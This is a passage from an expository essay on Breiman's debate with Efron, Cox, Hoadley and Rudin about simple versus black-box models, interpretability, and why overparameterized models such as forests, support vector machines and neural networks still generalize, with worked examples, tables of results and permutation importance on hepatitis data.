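Noise may not explain the whole pattern. The forest's error on the glass data was also high, but it was eight points lower than the tree's. The table contains only one kind of simple model, a tree grown by Breiman's own CART method. It shows that forests beat CART trees, a narrower claim than the Occam dilemma.

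When Efron objected to complex models, Breiman replied that science moves from simple to complex, as physics did from Newton's equations to general relativity. The comparison is loose because general relativity, though hard to apply, has equations that fit on one line and contain very few constants, while a random forest can contain thousands of fitted splits.

### Scorecards that regulators could read

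Hoadley's mild disagreement with Breiman was about this dilemma. His company, Fair, Isaac, had to sell its models to banks, and he said that clients insisted on being able to interpret them. He described a simplified version of a monthly credit-card score, in which the model used 12 monthly bills and 12 monthly payments as raw inputs to predict whether the customer would fall seriously behind in the next six months.

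The engineers first turned the 24 numbers into what they called characteristics, such as how many times in the last six months the customer had been more than two months late. They then divided customers into segments with a small tree and built a scorecard for each segment. A scorecard splits each characteristic into ranges and assigns points to each range, and the customer's score is the sum of the points. In an invented example, a customer gets 40 points for never having been late, 25 for one late payment and none for more than one. With about 100 characteristics, ten ranges for each and ten segments, the complete model had about 10,000 features, but a client could read it one card at a time.

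The engineers also constrained the points. The score had to fall as certain measures of late payment rose, even if the data suggested otherwise in some range. They shrank some weights and enlarged others to make up for known weaknesses in the data. They did this to satisfy clients, address legal considerations and produce a score that would last. Sometimes lawyers and regulators had to approve a model before the company could use it, and Hoadley said their approval required "super interpretability".

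His main evidence was a model he named the Fat Scorecard. He fitted one logistic regression to the whole population, intending to add small adjustments for particular groups later. He had 36 characteristics available, and a typical scorecard used about 15. Every version with 27 or more did equally well on the test sample, so he kept the one with 27, which had 162 weights. He then tried the adjustments, which would have captured interactions between characteristics, but none of them improved the test result. The Fat Scorecard also slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights that another researcher at the company had earlier built on the same data.

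The Fat Scorecard stayed ahead of a thinner, more traditional scorecard on Hoadley's three later test samples. The larger scorecard was thus more accurate, as Breiman would have expected, but the neural network's additional complexity did not improve accuracy further. Hoadley gave no error rates, did not say how the network performed in later years, and said that he couldn't claim the result would hold for every data set.

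The Fat Scorecard is also less simple than it looks. A client can see what each characteristic adds to the score, but the characteristics are complicated functions of the bills and payments. Much of the complexity is in these inputs, which people had designed and could name. Hoadley compared the scorecard to a sophisticated neural network with the characteristics as its hidden units.

Hoadley generalized from such contests to what he called the "Ping-Pong theorem", claiming that his company and Breiman could keep outdoing each other. Breiman would use random forests, and the company would respond with segmented scorecards, perhaps by adding characteristics and segments. Hoadley based this on experience and gave no proof. Each round would make the scorecard bigger, and in a long contest on one test sample, both sides would gain by tuning their models to that sample. But he had a good point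 against Breiman's table, because beating one simple model doesn't show that a forest can beat all of them.

Breiman replied that the company's method was an exception, but gave no comparison to support this. He told a story about a computer scientist who picked stocks with large neural networks. To satisfy clients, the man fitted decision trees to the networks' inputs and outputs and showed them the trees. Breiman concluded that accuracy has priority in both stock prediction and credit rating, and that interpretability "can be finessed". Fitting such trees would not have helped Hoadley, because his regulators had to approve the model that made the decisions.

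### Does noise make simple models good enough?

Rudin sides with Hoadley and thinks his experience is the norm. She argues that Breiman's Rashomon effect undermines his Occam dilemma, because noise produces large Rashomon sets and these are likely to contain simple models. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explain how noise leads analysts to use simpler classes of models. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, so results on the training data predict results on new data less reliably. An analyst who notices this overfitting switches to a simpler class, where an even simpler model may also do well.

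The example with errors of 10% and 2% shows the extra variation. A model with an error of $L$ has a variance of $L(1-L)$ per case, so on 1,000 cases a measured error of 10% typically varies by about 0.9 points and one of 34% by about 1.5 points. Noise also reduces the gap between the two models from 8 points to 3.2, so the complex model's advantage is both smaller and harder to detect.

Semenova and colleagues proved parts of this argument for particular kinds of noise and model. When they also added noise to the outcomes in four real data sets, the trees selected by cross-validation were shallower. But the conclusion holds only if the analyst finds by testing that simpler models do at least as well, which depends on the amount of data as well as the noise. With a million cases, the 3.2-point gap would be unmistakable, and a careful analyst would keep the complex model.

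Rudin's other argument is that Breiman had too narrow an idea of simplicity. He compared forests and neural networks with linear models and CART trees. In a linear model, the predicted risk that someone will commit another crime must change by the same amount with each year of age, whereas the real risk falls and then levels off. A generalized additive model can follow such a curve. It adds up a separate function of each input,

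$$f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_M(x_M),$$

and a reader can inspect each function as a graph. Scorecards are additive models whose graphs are made of steps.

CART trees are also worse than they could be, because CART picks the best question at each split without considering later ones. Suppose ozone alerts occur on days that are hot and still or cool and windy, and that the four combinations of weather are equally common. Half of the hot days then have alerts, as do half of the cool, still and windy days. Neither temperature nor wind alone helps CART predict alerts, although a tree that asks about both is always right. Newer programs search over whole trees, which Rudin says computers could not have done in 1984. According to Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, CART rarely finds a tree nearly as good as the best small tree, even after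 many runs on different parts of the data.

They tested the argument on credit records that FICO, formerly Fair, Isaac, had released for a competition. The task was to predict from 23 inputs who would default on a loan. The organizers wanted explanations of black-box models because they thought no accurate model of these data could be interpretable.

| Model | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% |
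| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% |

Each figure varied by about two points between test samples, so their order means little, but complexity brought no large gain. A tree with seven endpoints, which a program found in eight seconds, was correct about 72% of the time. These data suit Rudin's case well. The borrowers all seem to have been at high risk, and outcomes for such borrowers are hard to predict by any method. One input is called "external risk estimate", which suggests that someone had already done part of the modeling.

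Rudin also describes her own work on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City from dispatchers' typed notes and cable records going back to the 1880s. Boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression. The power engineers could understand the regression model, and their comments helped her team correct the data and refine the question. This made the predictions more accurate, a benefit that comparing methods on a fixed data set does not measure.

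### The theorem about simple models

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, gave the argument a mathematical form. Let $\mathcal{F}_1$ be a class of simple models inside a larger class $\mathcal{F}_2$. Let $R$ be the Rashomon set of $\mathcal{F}_2$, measured here on the training data with a margin of $\theta$. The theorem has two main assumptions:

- The loss is smooth. If two models are a distance $\delta$ apart, their losses on any case differ by at most $K\delta$, for some constant $K$.
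- The simple models are spread throughout $R$. Every model in $R$ has a simple model within distance $\delta$.

Suppose we pick as many models from $R$ as possible, with each pair more than $2\delta$ apart. Each has a simple model within $\delta$, and no two can share one, because they would then be at most $2\delta$ apart. So there are at least as many simple models as picked models. Each simple model's loss is at most $K\delta$ above that of the picked model it is near, so it also belongs to the Rashomon set if $\theta$ is large enough. A larger Rashomon set allows more picks and so guarantees more simple models.

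The second assumption is enough to imply that at least one accurate simple model exists, however small the Rashomon set is, because if every good model has a simple one close by, then so does the best model. A larger set only increases the number of accurate simple models.

Size matters more in another of their results, where the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, a sample of 526 is enough for a 99% chance that at least one simple model is close to the best. If only 0.1% are good, the sample must contain 5,156. Semenova and colleagues call this setting artificial and say that most of their conditions are hard to check in practice. They suggest an indirect sign, that many different methods perform about equally well on the same data.

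The second assumption fails for photographs, because a short tree or an additive model that uses the brightness of each pixel can't give nearly the same answers as a good neural network. A chair can appear anywhere in a picture, in any color and from any angle, so the brightness of one pixel is almost no help in determining whether the picture contains a chair. Simple models can fail badly even without noise. Suppose a lamp is on whenever an odd number of ten switches are up, and all settings are equally common. A tree that ignores even one switch is right half the time, and a tree that is always right needs 1,024 endpoints. Yet a person can state the rule in one sentence, so whether a problem has a simple solution depends on the kind of model the analyst allows.

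Rudin and colleagues accept that the Rashomon set can be extremely small when a complicated rule determines outcomes without noise. The same problem affects the stock picker's trees, because they are fitted to a neural network's outputs, which contain no noise. A small tree will usually lose accuracy in copying those outputs, even if another small tree could predict the actual market as well as the network does.

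Simple methods can also succeed when the data have little noise. Rudin and colleagues say that almost any method performs well on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because the classes are far apart. Breiman's results suggest a limit to this, since his single tree misread 17% of ZIP Code digits.

Noise does not always make simple models sufficient, either. Rudin counts language as a noise-free problem, which is reasonable for tasks such as identifying a document's topic. But predicting the next word is noisy, because several different words could usually follow. Yet the most successful models of text have billions of parameters, and larger ones predict it better. There is so much text to learn from that the noise does not hide the complicated patterns.

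### The evidence from tables of data

Most of the dispute concerns tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column a measured quantity such as age or income. Two older studies favored simple models. In 2019 Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies comparing machine learning with logistic regression for clinical predictions. Machine learning had no advantage on average in the comparisons at low risk of bias, but it did have one in those at high risk, which fits Efron's rule that new methods always look better. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict outcomes such as school grades and evictions for families that researchers had followed since a child's birth. Although the teams had thousands of variables, the best entries predicted poorly and did only slightly better than a regression with four.

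Newer benchmarks on a wider range of tables are less favorable to linear models. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 data sets from earlier studies and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks. They rated 16 kinds of model with the Elo system from chess, fixing an untuned random forest at 1000. A lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss. The 16 included linear models and the Explainable Boosting Machine, an additive model designed to be readable. Black boxes took the top three places. Two were neural networks and the third was LightGBM, a boosting program. Each combined several differently tuned versions of itself.

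Elo ratings measure how often a model wins, and a tiny win counts as much as a large one. *XNNTab* (2025) shows how much the gap between simple models and black boxes can vary. It compares models on seven data sets by F1 score, a measure of correct classification with a maximum of 1. On one data set, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost, another boosting program, scored 0.716. On another, they scored 0.476 and 0.942. A single decision tree scored 0.844 on the second data set, so about four fifths of the gap there came from using the wrong kind of simple model, but the remaining difference of 0.098 was still large.

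Additive models are a better test of Rudin's position than linear ones, and the results are mixed. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) reports that additive models built from small neural networks often do worse than XGBoost and than networks without the additive restriction. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds that additive models are competitive, particularly on small tables, except on data sets where the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many inputs. Two drugs, for instance, might each lower a patient's risk when taken alone but raise it when taken together. An additive model would add the two separate benefits unless the analyst included a term for that pair.

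An analyst also can't know in advance which simple model to try. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets. Boosted additive models and short formulas found by computer search did best at predicting numbers, but no method was consistently ahead at predicting classes. Methods that searched for very small models also took much longer to train. An analyst who tries one simple method, finds it inaccurate and switches to a black box may have missed a more accurate simple method.

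Pretrained networks are now the strongest competitors on tabular data. The best known, TabPFN, was trained on millions of simulated tables. It takes a new table as input, including the known outcomes, much as a language model takes a prompt, and predicts the missing outcomes without further fitting. On the 51 TabArena data sets, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports a rating of 1866 for the new version and 1631 for the previous one, which means the new version would win about four comparisons in five. Rudin's statement that enormous neural networks had not "made a dent" on noisy problems no longer holds for tables in general.

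It is closer to the truth in medicine. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, simulated patients whose true risks were known and registered the analysis in advance. The study tested whether predicted risks were correct, so that about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the event. In 44 of the 48 main scenarios, TabPFN-3.5 was equivalent to a form of logistic regression designed for rare events. It was better in the other four, which all had only 200 patients and an event rate of 3%. In half of the scenarios, risk followed a curve or depended on interactions between predictors, so the scenarios did not all favor a linear model.

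However, the margin for calling two models equivalent was wide. In 12 of the 48 scenarios, even a perfect model would have counted as equivalent to the regression. Across 1,000 randomly drawn designs, the pretrained models were better by more than the margin in 25% to 38% and worse in none. Ebrahim's results therefore support a small advantage for complexity in some clinical settings and no meaningful advantage in many others.

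Other clinical comparisons also find that more complex models are not reliably better. Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026) report in *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* that the pretrained networks had no overall lead. For emergency and critical care, *An empirical study of machine learning robustness and scalability* finds that XGBoost was often the strongest or most stable method, though the pretrained networks were catching up quickly. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) tests an older TabPFN using only half of its 12 layers. On one set of intensive-care records, this changed its score from 0.773 to 0.774, while XGBoost scored 0.819. A model can thus be much larger than a problem requires. But XGBoost is also a black box, so these three studies provide little evidence about whether a model that doctors could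 read would do as well.

### Where the trade-off is real

Breiman's dilemma holds for images, sound and text, where single pixels or letters mean little and the answer depends on how many of them combine. Fair, Isaac's engineers could turn bills and payments into characteristics that a banker would recognize. Researchers in image recognition tried for decades to design such inputs by hand, but networks that learned their own inputs eventually performed better.

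In tabular data, the dilemma arises when outcomes depend on complicated combinations of inputs and there are enough cases to learn them. It mostly disappears when outcomes are noisy, cases are few and the columns are already meaningful, as in much of medicine, criminal justice and consumer credit. Breiman's consulting work included both kinds of problem. Next-day ozone is noisy, while whether a compound contains chlorine is a fixed fact. Even so, he predicted chlorine with a single decision tree, after his team had used the chemistry to devise 1,500 questions.

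Rudin and colleagues recommend fitting black boxes first to see what accuracy is possible, then trying to match it with several modern interpretable methods. If a gap remains, its importance depends on the use. One extra error per thousand may be trivial in a mailing campaign but serious in cancer screening. A readable model can also justify some loss of test accuracy if it lets people find faults that the test set shares with the training data, as doctors did with the rule about asthma and pneumonia.

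## Why models with more parameters than data can still predict

The most accurate methods in Breiman's comparisons broke the old statistical rule of keeping the number of variables small. The mathematician Richard Bellman had coined "the curse of dimensionality" for the trouble that many variables cause. If each input is either high or low, ten inputs allow 1,024 combinations and 30 allow more than a billion, so nearly every new case is unlike any in the data. Breiman quoted a respected 1972 book's advice that features be "relatively few in number". Analysts usually deleted variables or replaced them with a few summaries.

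Breiman thought this threw away information. He proposed adding thousands of functions of the original variables, each of which might contain a little information about the response. His two main examples were methods for reading handwritten digits.

### Thousands of features for reading digits

Breiman borrowed the random choice of variables in his forests from Amit and Geman, who had used it to recognize handwritten digits. The US standards agency had collected the digits from more than 2,000 writers. Amit and Geman defined many thousands of small geometric features and grew over 1,000 shallow trees, choosing each split from 100 features picked at random. The forest averaged the probabilities that the trees gave for each of the ten digits. After training on 100,000 images, it misclassified 0.7% of 50,000 test images, a rate Breiman considered close to the limits of human error.

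The other example was Vladimir Vapnik's support vector machine. It treats each case as a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and looks for a hyperplane that separates two classes. A hyperplane is a flat boundary, such as a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. If one hyperplane separates the classes, many others usually do too, and the machine chooses the one farthest from the nearest points. Those points, called support vectors, alone determine where the hyperplane lies.

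Few data sets can be separated by a hyperplane in the original variables, so the analyst adds the variables' squares and products. A hyperplane in the enlarged space is a curved boundary in the original space. With products of up to four variables, 30 inputs become about 40,000 features. Each ZIP Code digit image has 256 pixels, which gives about 186 million features for 7,291 training images. A hyperplane separated these images and misclassified 4.1% of the test images, fewer than either Breiman's forest or the handcrafted neural network.

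### Vapnik's bound

Vapnik had proved that if a separating hyperplane exists, then

$$E[\text{generalization error}] \le \frac{E[\text{number of support vectors}]}{N-1},$$

where both averages are over training sets of $N$ cases from the same distribution. With 1,001 cases and an average of 50 support vectors, the expected error is at most 5%.

The number of features does not appear in the bound. The proof is based on a form of cross-validation. Suppose we remove one training case, fit the hyperplane again and test it on that case. If the case was not a support vector, the hyperplane stays where it was and still classifies the case correctly. Only support vectors can cause errors in this test, so the share of errors is at most the share of support vectors. Extra features can still do harm, but only by adding support vectors, which Breiman warned could happen.

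### Cox and Efron look for the catch

Cox wrote that the theorem matched experience with logistic regression, where complete separation is quite likely when there are many explanatory variables. But mainstream statisticians distrusted such results, because they thought the separation was unlikely to be real and the estimated plane was unstable. Cox suspected that the bootstrap and cross-validation could give "a quite misleading illusion of stability" here. He thought Breiman's methods would be better if the separation was subtle and stable, but that this could be settled only by experience in each application.

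Cox's doubt has a good geometric basis. When there are at least as many features as cases, a hyperplane can almost always separate the cases, whatever their labels. With 6,033 genes and 102 men, as in Efron's prostate data, a hyperplane could separate the men with odd telephone numbers from those with even ones. Separation alone is therefore no evidence of a real pattern. The digit results are better evidence because the test images were not used to fit the model.

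Efron's objection was more general. Most twentieth-century statistical theory dealt with unbiased estimates, which are right on average, and required far more data than parameters. Some of the new algorithms were overparameterized, meaning that they had more adjustable parameters than data points. Efron argued that, unless the bias-variance trade-off no longer applied, their success must depend on some form of biased estimation. Analysts might introduce the bias directly, by penalizing large weights in a linear model, or more subtly, by pruning a tree. In support vector machines it entered "surreptitiously", but he was sure it was somewhere in the theory. He wanted statisticians to find it, because they had few results about how well heavily biased methods can perform.

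Breiman replied that methods that can handle thousands of variables do surprise people trained to think in terms of bias and variance. But he wrote that this was "not voodoo statistics", since some simple theory already explained random forests. He agreed that more theory was needed, and in 1995 he had asked why neural networks with so many parameters do not overfit.

### One observation and two weights

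A small example illustrates hidden bias. Suppose a model predicts $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the only observation is $x = (1, 2)$ with $y = 5$. Any weights with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ fit perfectly, including $(5, 0)$, $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$. For a new case $x = (1, 0)$, these three choices of weights predict 5, 3 and 1.

Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, changes the weights step by step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. In this example each step adds

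$$0.1 \times (5 - w\cdot x) \times (1, 2)$$

to the weights, where 0.1 is the step size and $w \cdot x$ is the current prediction. If the weights start at zero, the first step takes them to $(0.5, 1)$ and the second to $(0.75, 1.5)$. The error halves each time, and the weights approach $(1, 2)$. Every step is a multiple of $(1, 2)$, so the weights never leave the line through zero in that direction. This line meets the line of perfect fits at a right angle, so gradient descent finds the shortest weight vector that fits. Its length is about 2.24, compared with 3.16 for $(3, 1)$ and 5 for $(5, 0)$.

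The algorithm tends toward short weights even though no one programmed it to. Researchers call such a tendency the implicit bias of training, and it depends on the starting point as well as the algorithm. For example, the same steps starting from $(2, -1)$ lead to $(3, 1)$.

This is also a bias in Efron's sense. Suppose nature's weights are $(3, 1)$ and we repeat the experiment many times with $x$ pointing in random directions. Each fit recovers only the part of $(3, 1)$ along $x$, and the fitted weights average $(1.5, 0.5)$, half the true values. No rule can avoid this problem, because different weights can produce the same observation. At $x = (1, 2)$, for example, $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$ do, so any rule gives the same answer for both and is wrong about at least one. A linear model with more parameters than data must therefore be biased, and it predicts well only if its bias suits the problem.

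A similar result holds for complete separation, the case Cox distrusted, in which a hyperplane can separate the classes. Gradient descent on a logistic regression then makes the weights grow without limit, but Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that the direction of the weights approaches the one a support vector machine would choose.

### Networks that memorize random labels

By the mid-2010s, large neural networks were predicting well with far more parameters than training cases. One possible explanation was that training could reach only fairly simple networks. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10. They replaced every label with one of the ten classes chosen at random, so that a frog might be labeled "truck", and trained standard networks with unchanged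 settings. These are the results without any penalty on the weights or other explicit protection against overfitting:

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three plain hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |

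The networks memorized the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only slightly longer than with the true labels. On ImageNet, which has more than a million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network learned 95.2% of the random labels.

Most guarantees about prediction at the time had the form

$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + C(\mathcal{H}, n),$$

where $C$ depends on the class of models $\mathcal{H}$ and the number of cases $n$, but not on the labels. With random labels, the small Inception network had a training error of zero and a test error of about 90%, so $C$ must be at least about 90 points. With the true labels, the class and the number of cases are the same, so $C$ is too. The bound then allows an error of 90% on real photographs, where the network's actual error was 14%. The standard measures of a class's flexibility, Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension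 and Rademacher complexity, both fail in this way. It does not help to count only the networks that training can reach, because training reached the ones that memorize.

This argument doesn't apply to Vapnik's support-vector bound, because that bound depends on the fitted model. With two classes and random labels, the expected error is 50%, so the bound implies that on average at least about half the cases are support vectors. With real labels there can be far fewer. The experiment therefore undermined guarantees based only on the class of models, but not those that also use the data.

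It doesn't contradict the older theorems either. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that these theorems give the conditions for a guarantee that holds for every possible distribution of data. A very flexible class of models can still do well on particular data without one.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the explicit protections contribute. Without them, the small Inception network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 89.1% to 85.8%. On ImageNet, the larger network's accuracy fell from 77.8% to 59.8%, a serious loss but still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Much of the bias must therefore come from elsewhere. One source seems to be the network's design. All three networks in the table fitted the true training labels perfectly and had similar numbers of parameters, yet their test accuracy ranged from 52%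 to 86%. Inception and AlexNet apply the same small filters all over the picture, so what they learn about a frog in one corner helps them recognize a frog in another, while the plain network has to learn each position separately.

### Double descent

Statistics textbooks teach that test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model grows, falling as the model captures more of the pattern and rising as it fits more of the noise. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) extended the curve past the point where the model fits the training data perfectly, in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. They used 10,000 images of handwritten digits and a two-layer network whose first layer was random and fixed. When several sets of weights fitted the data perfectly, they chose the set with the smallest norm. The test error fell, rose to a peak at 10,000 features, where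 the network could not classify digits at all, and then fell below its earlier minimum. They named this pattern double descent.

Linear regression shows how the peak arises. Suppose there are $n = 100$ cases and $d$ inputs, all independent draws from a bell curve with variance 1. The noise also has variance 1, and the true weight vector has length 1. When $d$ is above 101, the shortest perfect fit has an expected error, beyond the unavoidable noise, of

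$$\frac{n}{d-n-1} + \left(1-\frac{n}{d}\right).$$

The first term comes from fitting the noise and the second from the part of the signal that the fit misses. When $d$ is below 99, ordinary regression misses no signal, and the noise contributes $d/(n-d-1)$.

| Inputs | Error from fitting noise | Error from missed signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 98 | 98 | 0 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 | 0.02 | 100.02 |
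| 200 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 1.01 |

Near 100 inputs, there is little or no choice of fit, and the weights must be huge to match the noisy responses. With 1,000 inputs, there are many perfect fits, and the shortest one spreads the noise thinly over all the weights. It also shrinks the true weights to a tenth of their size on average, just as the one-observation fit halved them. The bias-variance trade-off therefore still holds beyond the peak, where the variance falls while the bias grows.

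The second descent does not by itself make a model useful. In this example, always predicting zero would give an error of 1.00, slightly lower than the error of the fit with 1,000 inputs. Extra inputs help when the response depends mostly on the strongest patterns in the inputs. The shortest fit then captures those patterns with modest weights and spreads the noise over many weak patterns, which hardly affect new predictions.

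Belkin and colleagues also reported double descent for random forests and a form of boosting. For forests, they first gave a single tree more leaves until it fitted the training data perfectly, then added more trees. Alicia Curth and colleagues objected in 2023 that such curves have the ordinary U shape when plotted against a better measure of complexity. The objection is convincing for forests, because the peak occurs where the measure of size changes from leaves to trees, and Breiman had already proved that adding trees does not cause overfitting. Curth and colleagues did not address deep networks.

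Many large models are not beyond the peak. Belkin and colleagues estimated that a network might need about a billion parameters to fit ImageNet perfectly, more than many ImageNet networks had. Large language models often have fewer parameters than there are words in their training text, so overparameterization cannot explain their success.

### What a small file guarantees

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the random-label results and double descent can be explained without a new theory of prediction, though they led many researchers to think deep learning needed one. Simple linear models show the same behavior, and physicists described double descent as early as 1989. Wilson argues that a model flexible enough to fit anything can still predict well if it also has a soft preference for simple fits. One example is a polynomial with powers up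 to 150 and a penalty that grows with the power. It fits a straight line to points that lie on one, but it can also fit every point of pure noise.

Wilson supports this with an old type of bound. Before seeing the data, assign each possible model $h$ a weight $P(h)$, with the weights adding up to at most 1. If errors lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every model satisfies

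$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}},$$

where $R$ is the error on new cases and $\hat R$ the error on the $n$ training cases. One choice is to give shorter computer files more weight, so that a model whose compressed file has $k$ bits gets a weight of about $2^{-k}$.

With 50,000 photographs and $\delta = 5\%$, a network that compresses to 1,000 bytes (8,000 bits) has an error on new photographs at most about 24 points above its training error. A network that has memorized 50,000 random labels cannot usually compress to less than about 166,000 bits, because anyone with the photographs could use it to recover the labels. The bound then adds 107 points to the training error, so it correctly guarantees nothing. This approach therefore passes the test that the class-based bounds failed. Wilson cites a 2022 proof, based on this approach, that a network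 with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, with 95% confidence.

Wilson also doubts that the training algorithm is the main source of the bias. In one experiment, researchers drew weights at random until they found networks with low training error, and these predicted about as well as networks trained in the usual way. This suggests that the great majority of weight settings that fit real data also predict well. The bias would then come mainly from the architecture. The method is far too slow for large networks, so the evidence is weaker for them.

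### Objections to the simplicity explanation

In *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, Shuofeng Zhang and Ard Louis (2025) examined the compression bounds that Wilson relies on. Compressing a network raises its training error from near zero to a large value, and this error makes up most of the bound. The complexity term hardly changes as the training set grows. The bound is a valid guarantee for the compressed network, but it does little to explain why the original network predicts well.

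Other measures have done worse. The path norm, for example, adds up the strength of all the connections through a network. When Zhang and Louis switched to another common training algorithm, the path norm fell from about 100,000 to about 0.1, while the test error barely changed. The length of the weights is also unreliable. In the 2016 study, preprocessing the digit images raised the length of the shortest fit from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error. Communications of the ACM's *Technical Perspective* on that study cites later work that found newer complexity measures were only weakly related to accuracy on new data.

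Zhang and Louis had more success with the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training data. A bound based on this probability correctly ranked digits, clothing and general photographs from easiest to hardest. This supports Wilson's view that much of the bias lies in the architecture. But the calculation leaves out how a network learns its own features during training, which may be why deep networks do better than older methods.

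Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the word "simple" because a model's description can be short in one language and long in another. The number of parameters is no better as a measure of simplicity. The curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ have a single parameter, but varying it can separate any number of suitably placed points in every possible way. The classical theorems are about the size of a class of models, so they apply equally to a small class of complicated models. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual model to its accuracy on new data. They conclude that a preference for simple models does not yet explain why networks predict well.

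Wilson's bound is compatible with this criticism. It too depends on the size of a class, because only a few models can have short files in any language chosen beforehand. It can certify a network that turns out to compress well, but it assumes that training on real photographs produces one. Wilson accepts that nobody fully understands why larger networks seem to compress better.

### How far Efron was right

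Efron was right about linear models, and theorists can write down the bias exactly. The random-label experiment leaves little doubt that neural networks have a bias too. The same networks could fit the true training labels perfectly and still misclassify nearly every new photograph, but ordinary training does not produce such fits. Researchers have traced parts of the bias to the architecture, the starting weights and the training algorithm. Efron's guess applies less well to random forests, because their advantage over single trees comes mainly from lower variance.

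Efron also hoped that theory would show how well such methods can perform, but it mostly has not done so for deep networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, by Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), is optimistic about the future but describes present understanding as "primitive". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory, lists what the classical bounds do not explain, including why training selects some perfect fits to the training data over others.

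The bounds also assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. A proof that a network's error on CIFAR-10 is at most 16.6% would therefore not apply to the new CIFAR-10 photographs that Recht and colleagues collected, on which published models were less accurate.

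## Getting information out of a black box

A guarantee that a network predicts well does not show what it has learned about the process behind the data. Breiman counted information about nature as one of the two goals of statistics, although he has a reputation for not caring about it. Efron thought that the 2001 paper looked at first glance like "an argument against parsimony and scientific insight", but its longest section is about ways to get such information from models that nobody can read.

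Breiman's friends in biostatistics had told him that doctors can interpret a logistic regression and would choose it over a more accurate set of fifty trees. He thought this was a false choice. He wanted accurate information about how the inputs relate to the response, and reading a simple equation is only one way to get it. He claimed that a model with higher predictive accuracy gives more reliable information about the mechanism, and that algorithmic models can therefore reveal more about nature than data models can. In his paper on random forests, he also wrote that many applications require some understanding of how the forest works. He devoted one of his 2002 Wald lectures for the Institute of Mathematical Statistics to looking inside the black box.

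### Shuffling one variable at a time

Breiman's main tool was permutation importance, which measures how much worse a forest predicts when one variable carries no information. Each tree is tested on the cases left out of its bootstrap sample.

1. Run the missed cases down the tree and count the errors.
2. Pick a variable, such as a blood test, and shuffle its values among these cases. Each patient now has another patient's result for that test, while the rest of the record stays the same.
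3. Run the altered cases down the same tree and count the errors again.
4. Repeat for every tree. The variable's importance is the percentage by which shuffling it raises the error rate.

If shuffling patients' results on a blood test raised the error rate from 12% to 18%, the blood test's importance would be 50%. This method doesn't require reading the trees, and with an ordinary test set it works for any predictive model.

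### The hepatitis patients

Breiman's main example was a data set of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 variables for each patient. Diaconis and Efron had found that the choice of important variables in this data set was unstable. Breiman averaged the errors over 100 random splits of the data, as he had for his other small data sets.

| Method | Variables used | Error | Equivalent number of patients |
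|---|---|---|---|
| Predict that everyone survives | None | 20.6% | 32 |
| Logistic regression | All 19 | 17.4% | 27 |
| Logistic regression | 7 and 11 | 22.9% | 35 |
| Logistic regression | 12 | 15.7% | 24 |
| Logistic regression | 17 | 19.3% | 30 |
| Random forest | All 19 | 12.3% | 19 |
| Random forest | 12 alone or 17 alone | 14.3% | 22 |

Analysts usually rank the variables in a logistic regression by dividing each coefficient by its standard error. This put variables 7 and 11 first, but a regression on those two did worse than predicting that everyone would survive. Permutation importance in the forest instead ranked variables 12 and 17 highest, the correlated pair that Breiman blamed for the instability. When Breiman shuffled the variables in the logistic regression too, neither 12 nor 17 ranked in the top three. He concluded that the regression failed to identify the important variables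 because it extracted so little information from the data, and that an analyst who never measured its accuracy might not have noticed.

Breiman's warning about models whose accuracy has not been measured is convincing, since the regression beat the simplest possible rule by only five patients. His comparison of the two kinds of model is weaker, because the forest beat the full regression by only about eight patients. Repeating the split 100 times averages out the chance variation between splits, but every repetition uses the same 155 patients. For example, the forest might have been right about 14 patients whom the regression got wrong, and wrong about six whom the regression got right. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in nine. Breiman did not report how many patients the methods disagreed about, so readers cannot do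 this calculation with the real numbers.

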